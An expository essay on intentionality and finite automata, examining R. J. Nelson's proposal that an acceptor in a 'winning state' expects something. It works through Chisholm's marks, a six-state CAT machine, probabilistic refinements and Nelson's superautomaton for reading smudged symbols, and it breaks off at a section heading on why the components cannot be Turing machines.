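# Whether a finite automaton can expect anything or be about anything

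## What aboutness is and what a finite automaton is

In philosophy, intentionality, or aboutness, is the property of being about something or directed at something. A belief about icebergs has this property, but an iceberg does not (Dennett and Haugeland, *Intentionality*, 1987). An intentional state's content is what the state is about, together with how the state presents it. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of states. It reads symbols one at a time and gives a yes or a no when they run out. It does not look much like a mind, but the philosopher R. J. Nelson proposed that such a machine can expect something, and expecting is a clear case of an intentional state. Judging that proposal requires a fairly exact understanding of both aboutness and finite automata.

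The word "intentionality" can mislead at first because it has no special link with doing things on purpose. An intention to catch a train is an intentional state, but so are a fear of dogs, a hope for rain and the belief that Paris is in France. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets.

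### Brentano's thesis

Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. He wrote that every mental phenomenon has the "intentional inexistence" of an object, a phrase he took from the medieval schoolmen. In love something is loved, and in judgement something is affirmed or denied. He added that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like" this feature.

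The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three claims in Brentano's passage. First, mental states are directed at things other than themselves. Second, those things have "inexistence", which may mean that they exist in the mind, that they need not exist at all, or both (scholars still disagree). Third, all mental states, and only mental states, have these features. People usually mean the third claim when they speak of Brentano's thesis. If it is true, either no machine state is about anything, or a machine with a state that is about something has, to that extent, a mind.

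Brentano was puzzled that aboutness looks like a relation but does not behave like one. If one thing is larger than another, both must exist, but when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. Chisholm (1952), in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, illustrates this with a horse that can expect to get his oats in ten minutes even if no oats ever come, but cannot eat oats that are not there.

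### Chisholm's three marks

"Direction upon an object" is a metaphor, and Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, complains with some justice that it gives no clear test. Roderick Chisholm tried to give one in *Perceiving* (1957). He turned from mental states to the sentences that report them, and listed three marks of an intentional sentence, any one of which is enough. Suppose that Anna is at home, waiting for the post.

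**The object need not exist.** A simple sentence is intentional if it uses a name or description in such a way that neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the expression applies to something, or that it applies to nothing. "Anna expects a letter from her landlord" is intentional because, whether or not she expects one, the landlord may or may not have written it. "Anna opens a letter from her landlord" is not, because there has to be a letter for her to open.

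**The embedded claim need not be true.** Chisholm counts a sentence that contains a whole clause as intentional if neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true, or that it is false. "Anna expects that the postman will ring" leaves open whether he will, and so does "Anna does not expect that the postman will ring." Without the denial, the test would also count talk of abilities as intentional. "He is able to visit India" does not imply that he will go or that he won't, but "He is not able to visit India" implies that he won't.

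**Terms for the same thing cannot always be exchanged.** A sentence containing a name or description is intentional if replacing that term with another for the same thing gives a sentence that does not follow from the original, even when we add the premise that both terms pick out the same thing. For example, if Anna expects the postman to ring, and the postman is last night's lottery winner without her knowing it, it does not follow that Anna expects last night's lottery winner to ring. But if the postman rings the bell, then the lottery winner rings the bell, whatever Anna knows. Philosophers call this failure of exchange "intensionality", with an s. It is a feature of language, and its similarity in spelling to "intentionality" has caused a good deal of confusion.

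Chisholm used these marks to restate Brentano's thesis as a claim about vocabulary. In his version, we can describe the merely physical without intentional sentences, but to describe believing, wanting or expecting, we need either intentional sentences or special terms that have no use outside psychology.

The word "needs" matters here because people often use intentional sentences about physical things without needing to. Chisholm's example is "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12." We can say instead, without losing anything, that if you press the keys marked 7 and 5, the register yields a slip marked 12. He claims that no such paraphrase exists for Anna. Invented jargon does not help either. A psychologist may write that a dog "has an F-expectancy" instead of writing that it expects food. The new phrase has none of the three marks, but as Chisholm observes, the only way to explain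 it is to say that the dog expects food. Anyone who holds that a machine expects the letter T therefore has to show that this sentence, unlike the one about the cash register, cannot be replaced by a description of inputs and outputs.

The marks are imperfect and fail in both directions. Some sentences have a mark but describe nothing mental. Allen repeats an example from W. V. Quine: the number of planets was nine (as astronomers then counted), and nine is necessarily greater than seven, but it is not necessary that the number of planets be greater than seven. Exchange fails here, though the subject is arithmetic and astronomy. Statements of natural law behave similarly. Conversely, some reports of states that seem plainly intentional lack marks. "Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline" can be true only if the embedded claim is true. And because Émile Ajar was the novelist Romain Gary's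 pen name, anyone who saw Gary saw Ajar, so exchange works even for plain seeing. According to Allen, Chisholm came to think that failed exchange was not an adequate criterion of the psychological, though Dale Jacquette has argued that the counterexamples are only apparent.

So a description of a machine could have one of the marks even if the machine's states were not about anything. The marks are better as symptoms of aboutness than as a definition of it. "Expects" shows all three, unlike "knows" and "sees", so expecting is a cleaner test case than knowing or seeing.

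### What expecting adds to reacting

Many things are disposed to react without expecting anything. A roof may be vulnerable to future hurricanes. That sentence has the first of Chisholm's marks, since there may never be another hurricane, but Chisholm rewords it without loss to say that if there should be hurricanes, the roof would suffer damage. If no hurricane comes, the roof has not made a mistake, because it only had a disposition that was never triggered.

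By contrast, if the postman doesn't ring, Anna's expectation was mistaken, even if she has fallen asleep and never notices. An expectation specifies in advance how things will go, so it is correct or mistaken depending on what happens. A disposition, such as salt's tendency to dissolve in water, links a trigger to a response without making any outcome the correct one.

Chisholm based a definition on this feature, using the terms "fulfil" and "disrupt", which he borrowed from Edmund Husserl. On this definition, someone expects an event E if he is in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if and only if E occurred, or that would be disrupted if and only if E did not occur. If one could then explain "fulfil" and "disrupt" in physical terms, say as reinforcement and shock, one would have explained expecting without using any intentional word. Chisholm thought that expectation was among the simplest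 intentional phenomena and that anyone who wanted to refute Brentano should start there.

He did not think the attempt would succeed. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. By the definition, he is in a state that meeting her would fulfil or that missing her would disrupt. But he may meet his aunt and take her for someone else, or meet a stranger and take the stranger for his aunt. If he believes that the railway station is the bus terminal, meeting her there will surprise him. If he is in a hurry and doesn't much care about his aunt, he may feel nothing whether he meets her or not. The definition can be repaired for each case by adding that Jones recognises her, that he knows where he is, or that he is looking for her, but each addition uses another intentional word, which the definition had to avoid.

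Chisholm was less sure about simpler creatures. When a bell rings and a dog gets ready for food, physiologists may one day identify the state that food would reinforce and the absence of food would upset. Chisholm says this would show that the dog's situation is not intentional after all. But by his own account, a physical definition of expecting in general would show that Brentano was wrong, and that a state describable in purely physical terms may be an expectation. The same kind of physical description cannot support both conclusions. Someone who thinks machines can expect things will favor the second and a critic the first, and the dog's physiology doesn't settle which is right.

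### The finite automaton

The standard definition of a finite automaton goes back to Rabin and Scott's 1959 paper, *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*. They describe a black box with a typewriter keyboard. Someone types a string of symbols and presses a button to mark the end, and a light shows "yes" or "no". The only internal details that concern them are that the box is always in one of a finite number of states, and that its current state and the next symbol together determine the state that follows.

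In the notation now usual, which the University of Calgary's *Introduction to Deterministic Finite Automata* sets out, a finite automaton is a list of five things, (Q, Σ, δ, q0, F):

- Q is a finite, non-empty set of states.
- Σ is the alphabet, a finite set of symbols.
- δ is the transition function, which assigns to every pair of a state and a symbol exactly one next state.
- q0, a member of Q, is the start state.
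- F, a subset of Q, is the set of accepting states. These are the states in which the "yes" light is on if the input stops there.

The machine has no other parts. "Deterministic" means that δ gives exactly one next state for each state and input symbol. Rabin and Scott preferred these machines to Turing machines, the usual mathematical model of a computer, because a Turing machine may need an amount of tape that nobody can bound in advance, and no physical computer has unlimited memory.

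A small example has the alphabet A, B, C, O, R, T and six states, q0, q1, q2, q3, q4 and d. The start state is q0, and the only accepting state is q3. The table gives δ, with the next state listed in the row for the present state and the column for the symbol.

| State | A | B | C | O | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | d | d | q1 | d | d | d |
| q1 | q2 | d | d | q4 | d | d |
| q2 | d | d | d | d | q3 | q3 |
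| q3 (accepting) | d | d | d | d | d | d |
| q4 | d | q3 | d | d | d | d |
| d (dead) | d | d | d | d | d | d |

Thirty of the thirty-six entries are d, and once the machine is in d, no input takes it out again.

The table covers single symbols. To say what the machine does with a whole string, one extends δ to a function δ⋆ that takes a state and a string. Write λ for the empty string, the string with no symbols in it. Then two clauses suffice:

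δ⋆(q, λ) = q

δ⋆(q, wa) = δ(δ⋆(q, w), a), for any string w and symbol a

Reading the empty string leaves the machine in the same state. To find the state it reaches on a longer string, we find the state it reaches on all but the last symbol, then look up that state and the last symbol in the table. The machine accepts a string w if δ⋆(q0, w) is in F, and otherwise it rejects w. "Accept" and "reject" are technical terms and mean only this.

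On the input CAT, C leads from q0 to q1, A leads from q1 to q2, and T leads from q2 to q3. So δ⋆(q0, CAT) = q3, which is in F, and the machine accepts. With CAB the first two steps are the same, but the entry under B in row q2 is d. So δ⋆(q0, CAB) = d, and the machine rejects. It accepts only CAT, CAR and COB. It rejects CATT, for instance, because the first T leads to q3 and the second leads from q3 to d.

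The machine also rejects CA, which leaves it in q2. One more T would then produce a "yes", whereas after CAB no further input would. Nelson based his account of expecting on this difference.

By the definition of δ⋆, δ⋆(q, xy) = δ⋆(δ⋆(q, x), y) for any strings x and y. In words, the past affects what the machine does next only through the state it left the machine in. CAT, CAR and COB all end in q3, so nothing the machine does afterwards depends on which of them it read. A theorem that Rabin and Scott credit to A. Nerode generalizes this point. Given a set of strings, two strings are equivalent if adding the same ending to both always gives results that are either both in the set or both outside it. Some finite automaton accepts exactly that set if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings. For the set CAT, CAR and COB there are six classes, one for each state in the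 table, so no machine with fewer states can accept exactly that set. The states of this machine record just the part of the past that affects which endings will still lead to acceptance. Somebody might understandably see a faint likeness to looking ahead in that.

### The table and the device

The table is an abstract mathematical object. A physical system realises it when the system's states and changes match the states and transitions in the table. The University of Calgary notes illustrate this with a traffic light, describing the physical light first and then the five-part list that models it. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Automaton, finite*, makes a related distinction between defining an automaton by how it functions and defining it by its elements and their connections.

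Very different things can realise the same table. An engineer could build the CAT machine out of relays, with six keys and a lamp. A child could realise it with a coin and six circles on a sheet of paper, moving the coin as someone calls out letters. If q2 is an expectation solely because of its place in the table, then the coin in the q2 circle is an expectation too.

Rabin and Scott note that a real machine may pass through several states between one symbol and the next, and the table records only the last of them. The describer seems to have some say in which physical conditions count as states, though philosophers dispute how much. The accepting states raise a similar worry, because F plays no part in the moves. If d were the accepting state instead of q3, the machine would go through the same states on the same strings, but it would accept every string that leaves it in d and reject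 CAT. Rabin and Scott call the members of F "designated final states", which implies that people choose them.

### Original and derived intentionality

Derived intentionality is aboutness that a thing has only because someone uses or interprets it. The printed word "cat" is the standard kind of example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds pictures and signposts. Chisholm argues that it is less misleading to say that German speakers use the word *Einhorn* to refer to unicorns than to say that the word refers to them. He quotes John Hospers, who compared the meaning of a sentence to moonlight, which really comes from the sun.

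Original intentionality is aboutness that does not depend on anyone else's use or interpretation. On the ordinary view, Anna's expectation that the postman will ring is an example, because it is about the postman whether or not anyone else consults or interprets her.

Some philosophers draw the line elsewhere or deny that there is one. John Searle draws it between minds and computers, holding that a program has only the aboutness that its users give it. Daniel Dennett also once held that the intentionality of computers is derived, but by 1987, as Allen recounts, he had come to say the same of human beings, whose bodies natural selection shaped as survival machines for their genes. If Dennett is right, showing that a machine's states have only derived aboutness does not show that they differ in kind from Anna's.

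In the CAT machine the distinction applies at two levels. The string CAT makes an English reader think of an animal. This connection plainly comes from the reader, because the table contains only six letters and the machine would work just as well for someone who had never heard of cats. The second level is the letters themselves. In q2 the machine will go to q3 on T or on R, so if q2 is an expectation of anything, it is presumably an expectation of one of those two letters. It is much less obvious that this also comes from a reader. Someone did choose to call one physical event "T" and one lamp "yes", but that does not settle the question, since Anna's expectation of the postman does not depend on anyone's choice to call him "the postman".

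The transition table determines which state each input string leads to, and an engineer can check whether a given device matches it. There are also facts about how the device came to be there, what in its surroundings affects it, and what people use it for. Which of these facts, if any, would make one of the device's states an expectation of something?

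## The winning state as an account of expecting

R. J. Nelson taught philosophy at Case Western Reserve University and wrote a textbook of automata theory before he published his main work on the mind. In *The Logic of Mind* (1982; second edition 1989), he defended a view he called mechanism, which holds that the human mind is a system of computational rules embodied in the nervous system, and that these rules account for perception, belief, desire and other forms of intelligence. Many people already held similar views, but Israel (1985), in a review of the book, thought it stood out because Nelson specified what kind of machine a person is, in enough detail for others to raise detailed objections.

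Nelson's candidate was the nondeterministic finite automaton, whose table may allow several next states for the same state and symbol. He rejected the universal Turing machine because human memory is finite. The nondeterminism makes no difference here, since Rabin and Scott proved that every nondeterministic finite automaton has a deterministic counterpart that accepts the same strings.

Nelson aimed to define "takes", "expects", "believes" and "desires" without using any intentional word in the definitions, a task Chisholm thought impossible. He published *On Machine Expectation* in 1975 and took up the wider problem again in *Naturalizing Intentions* (1984). In *The Concept of Superautomaton* (1985), he claims that ordinary logic and standard machine theory, together with one special construction, are enough to analyse "expectation". He borrowed Chisholm's test that a good definition of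 expecting must connect it in the right way with what would fulfil or disrupt the state. The theory excluded raw feelings such as pain from the start, and in *Mechanism and intentionality* (1988) Nelson made an exception for conscious attitudes as well. So the theory fits the expectation that makes someone stumble over a missing stair better than it fits Anna's conscious waiting for the post.

### Nelson's definition

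Nelson (1992), in *Naming and Reference*, gives the definition in two steps. He calls a machine that answers yes or no an acceptor. A state of an acceptor is a winner if and only if there is some input that the acceptor, starting from that state, accepts. In the notation already used for the CAT machine:

q is winning if and only if there is a string y such that δ⋆(q, y) is in F.

An acceptor for a "expects a if and only if it is in a winning state". Here a is either an individual, such as a particular politician, or a property, such as being a dog.

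Nelson's example is an acceptor for strings in which 0 and 1 alternate. After 010 it is in a winning state, because 10 or 101 would continue the pattern, so it expects an alternating string. After 0110 no further input can make the string alternate, so it no longer expects one. Nelson adds that "winners do not always win", since the next symbol after 010 may be another 0.

By this definition, when the CAT machine is in q2, having read CA, it expects a string of the kind it accepts (CAT, CAR or COB), rather than a T in particular. It expected the same thing in q0, before it had read anything, and would still expect it in q4, although CO has ruled out both CAT and CAR. Further input can end the expectation but cannot change what is expected. Strictly, the acceptor does the expecting, and the state is only the condition it must be in. This fits Nelson's general view, which Israel endorses, that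 beliefs and desires are better thought of as whole automata than as automaton states.

Alternating strings are not an ideal example, because every beginning of one is also an alternating string. After 010 the acceptor is already in an accepting state, so this case does not distinguish expecting something from having it. A better example is another of Nelson's machines, which reads a's and b's and accepts a string only if the b's come in separate runs of exactly three. After aab it is not in an accepting state, but two more b's would put it in one.

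Nelson insists that he is not speaking metaphorically when he writes that an acceptor expects something, because "abstraction is not metaphor". A few pages later he writes that his analysis of perceiving, which builds on expecting, will "explain away the intentional quality". These remarks seem to conflict, much as Chisholm's two verdicts on physical definitions did. They are compatible if defining expectation in machine terms is like explaining heat as molecular motion, which leaves heat real, but not if "explaining away" means that nothing was really expecting anything.

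### Finding the winning states

The definition covers strings of any length, and there are infinitely many of them, so nobody can check that a state is not winning by trying every string. Nelson points out that if the acceptors were full Turing machines, the question would amount to the halting problem, which no general procedure solves. He therefore restricts them to weaker machines, at most pushdown automata, which are finite automata that also have a stack for memory.

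For a finite automaton the check is short, because we can work backwards from the accepting states:

1. Put every accepting state on a list.
2. Add every state from which a single symbol leads to a state on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

In the CAT machine, the list starts with q3 alone. The row for q2 has q3 under R and T, and the row for q4 has q3 under B, so q2 and q4 join the list. Then q1 joins because A leads from it to q2, and q0 joins in the round after that because C leads from it to q1. The next round adds nothing, since all six entries in the row for d are d. Every state except d is therefore winning.

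After k rounds the list contains exactly those states from which some string of at most k symbols leads to acceptance. Every round but the last adds at least one state, so in a machine with n states at most n − 1 rounds add anything. A winning state therefore always has an accepted continuation shorter than n symbols, and there is no need to examine longer ones.

The inclusion of q3 on the list is debatable. No symbol leads from q3 to an accepting state, so it is winning only because the empty string λ counts as a continuation. Automata theory normally allows the empty string, but Nelson's wording leaves unclear whether an "input" may be empty. If it may, the CAT machine still expects one of its words after reading that word in full. If it may not, the expectation stops when the word is complete, which is closer to how we talk about Anna once the postman has rung.

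### What each state still accepts

A more informative description of a state lists everything that would lead from it to acceptance. Write Acc(q) for the accepted continuations of q:

Acc(q) = the set of all strings y such that δ⋆(q, y) is in F.

| State | Input that leads there | Accepted continuations |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | λ | {CAT, CAR, COB} |
| q1 | C | {AT, AR, OB} |
| q2 | CA | {T, R} |
| q4 | CO | {B} |
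| q3 | CAT, CAR or COB | {λ} |
| d | any other input, such as CAB | ∅ (none) |

The last two rows look alike, but in q3 the machine needs no more input, while in d no further input can lead to acceptance. A state is winning exactly when its set has at least one member, so whether a state is winning depends only on whether its set is empty, not on which members it has.

When a new symbol arrives, we keep the strings in the set that begin with it and cross off their first letter. In q1, where the set is {AT, AR, OB}, A leaves {T, R}, O leaves {B}, and B leaves nothing. This looks much more like an expectation that develops as the input arrives than Nelson's unchanging "one of CAT, CAR and COB" does.

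Under the equivalence in Nerode's theorem, which textbooks usually call the Myhill–Nerode equivalence, two inputs are equivalent exactly when they leave the machine with the same accepted continuations. Each set in the table therefore belongs to one of the six classes. The label "winning" applies to five of these classes and doesn't distinguish between them. It indicates only whether the machine can still reach acceptance, and omits everything else the machine retained from its input.

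The sets also depend only on which words the machine accepts and what it has read, not on how it is built. Giving the CAT machine a separate dead state for every kind of mistake would make its table longer, but the accepted continuations after CA would still be T and R. This is an advantage if two machines that accept the same words and have read the same letters ought to expect the same thing.

This account would not satisfy Nelson completely, because he wanted a machine's way of computing to matter too. He explains the switch between two ways of seeing an ambiguous drawing of a cube by using two acceptors that accept exactly the same drawings but derive from machines that compute different functions. After the same input, both acceptors have the same set of accepted continuations. These sets can therefore give the object of an expectation, but they omit part of what Nelson would count as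 the way the expectation presents that object.

Even so, Nelson's own theory needs something like these sets. When an acceptor receives a smudged symbol, its program must determine which clear symbols would keep it in a winning state. This requires more information than the fact that it is in one now.

### Being possible and being expected

A winning state is one from which acceptance is possible. But we know many things to be possible without expecting them, as a few cases show.

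An acceptor over the CAT machine's six letters could accept only one string, which is eight letters long. There are 6⁸ = 1,679,616 strings of that length. The acceptor's start state is winning because one of them leads to acceptance, so by Nelson's definition the acceptor expects that string before it has read a letter. Similarly, some draw would make a single ticket win a lottery of the same size, but a sensible ticket holder does not expect that draw.

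The start state of every acceptor is winning unless the acceptor rejects everything. This causes a problem when Nelson applies his account to people. He describes a man called Schmid, who is waiting in a crowd for President Bush and shouts "Bush" when a tall advance man appears. On Nelson's account, Schmid has an acceptor for Bush, and it is in a winning state. But Schmid can presumably recognise Saddam Hussein as well (Nelson says Schmid would probably not mistake the President for him), so he also has an acceptor for Saddam Hussein. Before anybody appears, that acceptor is in its start state, which is winning, so by the definition it expects Saddam Hussein, even though Schmid does not.

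Nelson could reply that Schmid's acceptor for Saddam Hussein is switched off. When he discusses ambiguous figures, he says that only one of the rival acceptors is switched on at a time, and that the organism's attention determines which. But then attention, rather than the winning state, would explain why Schmid expects Bush. Attention is also directed at an object, so it would need its own machine definition. Nelson does allow many acceptors to run at once, with many expectations met and disrupted together, and he leaves the question of how an organism chooses among them to empirical research.

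Explaining expectation by accepted continuations raises a related problem at q2. If the machine expects T because T would lead to acceptance, then for the same reason it expects R. Both letters can be possible, but if the machine expects T and also expects R, at least one of those expectations must be wrong. We can avoid this by saying that the machine has one expectation, that the next letter will be T or R. That is coherent, and the other four letters would go against it. But it treats a letter that hardly ever comes next the same as one that nearly always does.

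Nelson's definition is even less informative for some other machines. One such machine reads a's and b's and accepts a string if the number of a's is even. It needs two states, "even" and "odd". Each a moves it from one to the other, b changes nothing, and "even" is the accepting state. From "even" the empty string is an accepted continuation, and from "odd" a single a is. Both states are therefore winning, so by that definition the machine always expects a string with an even number of a's. No symbol can end that expectation, and it fails only if the input stops while the machine is in "odd".

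The accepted continuations do distinguish these two states. They are the strings with an even number of a's from "even" and those with an odd number from "odd". But they do not favor either symbol as the next one. Exactly half of the strings of any given length above one lead to acceptance from either state, and the proportion is the same among those that begin with a and among those that begin with b.

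Nelson restates the definition in "dispositional phrasing", so that a state is a winner when some input would be accepted from there. Chisholm's paraphrase of the roof's vulnerability to hurricanes had the same form. If q2 differs from the roof, it must be because one outcome counts as acceptance, and that may depend on whoever chose the accepting states.

In Nelson's defence, he needs expecting to involve little more than possibility. He uses the notion mainly to explain how a machine can read a smudged symbol as a clear one, and for that purpose it matters only whether some reading leaves a yes possible. Chisholm's condition doesn't require more either, because it concerns what would fulfil or disrupt a state, not how likely that is. But "being open to" would describe a winning state better than "expecting" does, because a person is open to many things at any moment and expects few of them.

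### Requiring every continuation to succeed

If one accepted continuation is not enough, we might require every continuation of a fixed length k to be accepted. A machine in state q would then expect acceptance if and only if δ⋆(q, y) is in F for every string y of length k. When k = 0, this means only that q is already an accepting state. For larger k, it means that the machine will be in an accepting state after the next k symbols, whatever they are.

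This definition excludes the machine that accepts one string in 1.7 million, at least until it has read the whole string. It also excludes the even-number machine for every k above zero, because half of the continuations always fail. An acceptor that meets the stronger condition has good grounds for any expectation it may have.

But the CAT machine now never expects anything that is still to come. In q2, T and R succeed, but A, B, C and O fail. No row of the table has q3 in all six columns, so no state passes with k = 1. To pass with k = 2, a state would need all six letters to lead to states that pass with k = 1, and there are none. The same argument rules out every larger k.

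The machines that do meet the condition give the definition little support. One that accepts every string of three letters meets it at the start with k = 3, but only because it makes no difference which letters come. A machine whose only state is accepting accepts every string, so it meets the condition for every k, and nothing that happens could show it to be mistaken. Anna's expectation is about the postman's ringing because it would be mistaken if he did not ring. If a definition requires every continuation to succeed, no outcome could make the expectation mistaken, so the expectation is no longer about anything.

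A compromise is to say that a machine in a winning state expects a symbol if every accepted continuation begins with that symbol. Under this definition, the CAT machine expects C in q0, B in q4, and no particular letter in q1 or q2. Nelson's machine for runs of three b's expects a b after aab. These results are sensible and depend only on the table. But a combination lock that opens on 7, 3, 9 will open after the 7 only if a 3 comes next, and nobody would conclude that the lock expects a 3. The table determines what must come next for the machine to accept, but it contains no information about what will come next.

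### Adding probabilities

To include what is likely to come, we have to describe the source of the symbols as well as the machine that reads them. The physicist James Crutchfield and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have a suitable notion, which they call a causal state. Two pasts x and x′ belong to the same causal state if and only if

P(y | x) = P(y | x′) for every possible future y,

where P(y | x) is the probability that y follows, given that x has occurred. This resembles Nerode's equivalence, with a future's probability in place of its being accepted or not. Crutchfield and Shalizi work with sequences that run on without end, but the idea carries over to words if we mark where each one starts and stops.

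Suppose a source sends only the words CAT, CAR and COB. After C, it sends A 80% of the time and O 20% of the time. After CA, it sends T 90% of the time and R 10% of the time, and after CO it always sends B. CAT then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, CAR 0.08 and COB 0.20. The source has five causal states, which match q0 to q4. The causal state that matches q2 gives T a probability of 0.9 and R a probability of 0.1, whereas q2 specifies only that T and R are accepted.

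We can now say that R is possible after CA but unexpected. In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so T has about 0.15 bits of surprise and R about 3.3.

Probabilities also separate pasts that have the same accepted continuations. If the accepted words were CAT, CAR, COT and COR, then CA and CO would both have the accepted continuations {T, R}, and one state could serve for both. But if T follows CA nine times in ten and follows CO only one time in ten, a reader should expect T after CA and R after CO, so CA and CO belong to different causal states.

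The gain brings a difficulty, because an expectation is supposed to be correct or mistaken depending on what happens. If the state after CA merely gives T a probability of 0.9, and R comes, nothing was mistaken, since R ought to come one time in ten. We could say instead that the machine expects a letter whenever its probability is above some threshold, perhaps 0.8. Then it expects T after CA, and is mistaken if R comes. But suppose that the next ten words all begin with CA and that their last letters are independent. The machine will expect each word to end in T, but the probability that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so it won't expect that. Perhaps this is acceptable, because people have expectations like that too. A proofreader may expect each page of a long book to be free of errors without expecting the whole book to be.

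Another drawback is that causal states don't cover inputs that never occur. This source never sends CAB, so probabilities given CAB are undefined and no causal state corresponds to d, although the transition table does cover that case.

The most serious difficulty is that the 90% describes the source, not the machine. If the source changed so that R followed CA nine times in ten, the probabilities in the causal state would change too, but the CAT machine would have the same table and would still go from q2 to q3 on either letter. On this account the machine could never have the odds wrong, as people often do, because we always assign it the true odds.

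Nelson did write about probabilistic acceptors, but their probabilities are those of outputs rather than inputs. Such an acceptor gives its output with a certain probability, and the output counts as a yes if that probability is above a fixed level. Nelson uses this to suggest how groups of nerve cells that start without firm categories might acquire them through repeated stimulation. A machine that outputs yes for CAT nine times in ten has an uncertain response to a T, but it need not have any information about how often a T occurs.

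For the odds to be the device's own, something inside it has to depend on them. We could add a counter that keeps the number of T's in the last hundred words beginning with CA, which takes only a finite amount of memory. If the source then switched to R, the counter would stay near 90 for a while and the device would be wrong about its source, a kind of error the causal state could not have. But the counter would now hold the figure, so q2 would no longer be what makes the device expect a T. The counter is also, so far, only a record of past letters. To be an expectation about the next letter, it would have to affect what the device does before that letter arrives.

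## How a machine takes an unclear input to be something

People can often read a word with a smudged letter, partly because they expect one word rather than another. If a machine can expect things too, its expectations should similarly affect how it reads a smudge. In *On Mechanical Recognition*, Nelson (1976) set out to show that automata can recognise patterns in this way. He was answering an argument that Heffernan (1978) quotes in *Some Doubts About “Turing Machine Arguments”*. According to that argument, nobody could program a computer, even in principle, to recognise all patterns, because human recognition relies heavily on context and on grasping wholes whose parts may be poor, and people even "fill in the missing parts on the basis of expectations".

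Nelson defended four theses against this. He claimed that automata can recognise:

1. different types of pattern in one and the same set of instances, as people do with the ambiguous drawing of a cube;
2. the same pattern in different sets of instances, even sets with no member in common, as people recognise a tune in a new key;
3. incomplete or degraded patterns, with parts that are missing or indeterminate;
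4. family resemblances, which is Ludwig Wittgenstein's name for the overlapping likenesses among things, such as games, that may have no single feature in common.

He called his arguments "Turing machine arguments". In them he used elementary facts about automata and computability to argue that a machine with a certain ability is possible, without giving a design for one.

Heffernan had doubts about arguments of this kind. Nelson replied in *Turing Machine Arguments* (1980) that Heffernan questioned only certain background assumptions, not the four theses or the specific arguments for them. If so, they agreed that some machine could fill in a degraded pattern. But Nelson also wanted his paper to support mechanism as a hypothesis about human perception. Since two systems can reach the same answers in quite different ways, he must also assume that the machine does the same sort of thing as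 people do when they recognise or expect something.

The third thesis introduces expecting. Nelson uses "taking" to describe how a machine fills in an unclear input by treating it as a definite input that fits what its state expects.

### The superautomaton

Nelson briefly described the device in 1985 as a "superautomaton". An executive monitors several finite automata running in parallel. It has access to a stored copy of each automaton's transition table and some way to tell whether a given state is winning, meaning that further input could still lead from it to an accepting state.

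A symbol is unclear, in the formal sense, if it lies outside the component's alphabet, so that the component's table has no column for it. Write "?" for such a symbol. When a component reaches one, this happens:

1. The component stops.
2. The executive checks whether any string could still take the component from its present state to an accepting state. If none could, the executive rejects the input.
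3. If some string could, the executive finds the clear symbols that lead from the present state to a winning state, and picks one of them at random.
4. The component treats "?" as the symbol picked, and carries on.

Suppose the CAT machine receives C?T. The C takes it to q1, where it stops. From q1, the letters A and O lead to winning states. If the executive picks A, the machine goes to q2, and the T then takes it to q3, so it accepts. If the executive picks O, the machine goes to q4, and the T then takes it to the dead state d, so it rejects. If A and O are equally likely, it accepts half the time.

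| Input | What the executive does at each "?" | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| CA? | picks T or R | 1 |
| ?AT | picks C | 1 |
| C?T | picks A or O | 1/2 |
| C?C | picks A or O, but the last C then leads to d | 0 |
| CB? | rejects at once, because the machine is already in d | 0 |
| ??? | picks C, then A or O, then a letter that completes the word | 1 |

The rejection of C?C matters because it shows that the machine can't simply see what it expects to see. Nelson's acceptor for alternating 0s and 1s is a similar case. It reads 0101, then an unclear symbol, then 0. It takes the unclear symbol to be a 0, as it should, and the clear 0 that follows breaks the pattern. His example never requires a random choice, though, because only one digit can continue an alternating string.

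The CAT machine does require one, with slightly odd results. It accepts C?T only half the time but C?? every time, so smudging the T makes acceptance certain even though it removes information. This is because the executive has to pick a letter before the component reads the next one. A person who sees C?T looks at the T before deciding what the middle letter is. The argument Nelson opposed was about how people use context, but his procedure uses only the context before the gap.

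The procedure also ignores what the smudge looks like. A blot with a crossbar is more likely to be an A than an O, but the executive registers only that it isn't a clear letter. K. M. Sayre's *Recognition*, which both Nelson and Heffernan cite, attributes the difficulty of building machines that read handwriting to a confusion between classification and recognition. The superautomaton leaves the classification of individual marks to some other mechanism, which must already have sorted them into the six letters and the rest. Nelson could easily make the procedure take a smudge's appearance into account. The appendix to *Naming and Reference* allows for a whole set of degraded symbols, so he could give each one a list of letters that it might be. If the list for the blot with a crossbar contained A but not O, the machine would accept C?T every time.

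The procedure also needs one small correction. Step 2 has to require a string of at least one symbol, while step 3 has to allow the empty string. On CA?, the executive picks T because T leads to q3, which is winning only if the empty string counts as a continuation. Nelson's wording left that open, but his device can't fill in the last letter of a word without it. On CAT?, the machine is already in q3 when it meets the "?". If the empty string also counted in step 2, the executive would find that acceptance is possible and then have no letter to pick in step 3.

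### The machine's knowledge of itself

The central idea of the 1976 paper was a machine that "knows" its own structure. Nelson had good reason to put the word in quotation marks. If the superautomaton had to know, in the ordinary sense, that it was in a winning state, his definition of taking would rely on an intentional word, as Chisholm's repairs to the physical definition of expecting did.

He replaces the knowledge with the stored table. By his definition, an acceptor has a self-description if a larger machine that contains it also contains the acceptor's rules in coded form. He compares this to the genetic code and to a computer subroutine that calls itself. The executive looks up the present state in the coded table and finds the symbols that lead to winning states, which it can do without understanding what a table is.

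Nelson did not claim to have designed such a machine. He appealed to the recursion theorem of mathematical logic, which implies that some Turing machines can produce and use descriptions of themselves. He credited the basic insight to others, including John von Neumann for his work on self-reproducing machines, and ultimately to Kurt Gödel for his work on arithmetic.

With several components, the device can take one mark to be two things at once. Suppose a second component accepts only BAT and BAR. Given ?AT, the CAT machine takes the "?" to be a C, the second component takes it to be a B, and both accept. An organism would have to break such a tie before acting, but Nelson's 1985 procedure includes no way to do so.

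### Why the components cannot be Turing machines

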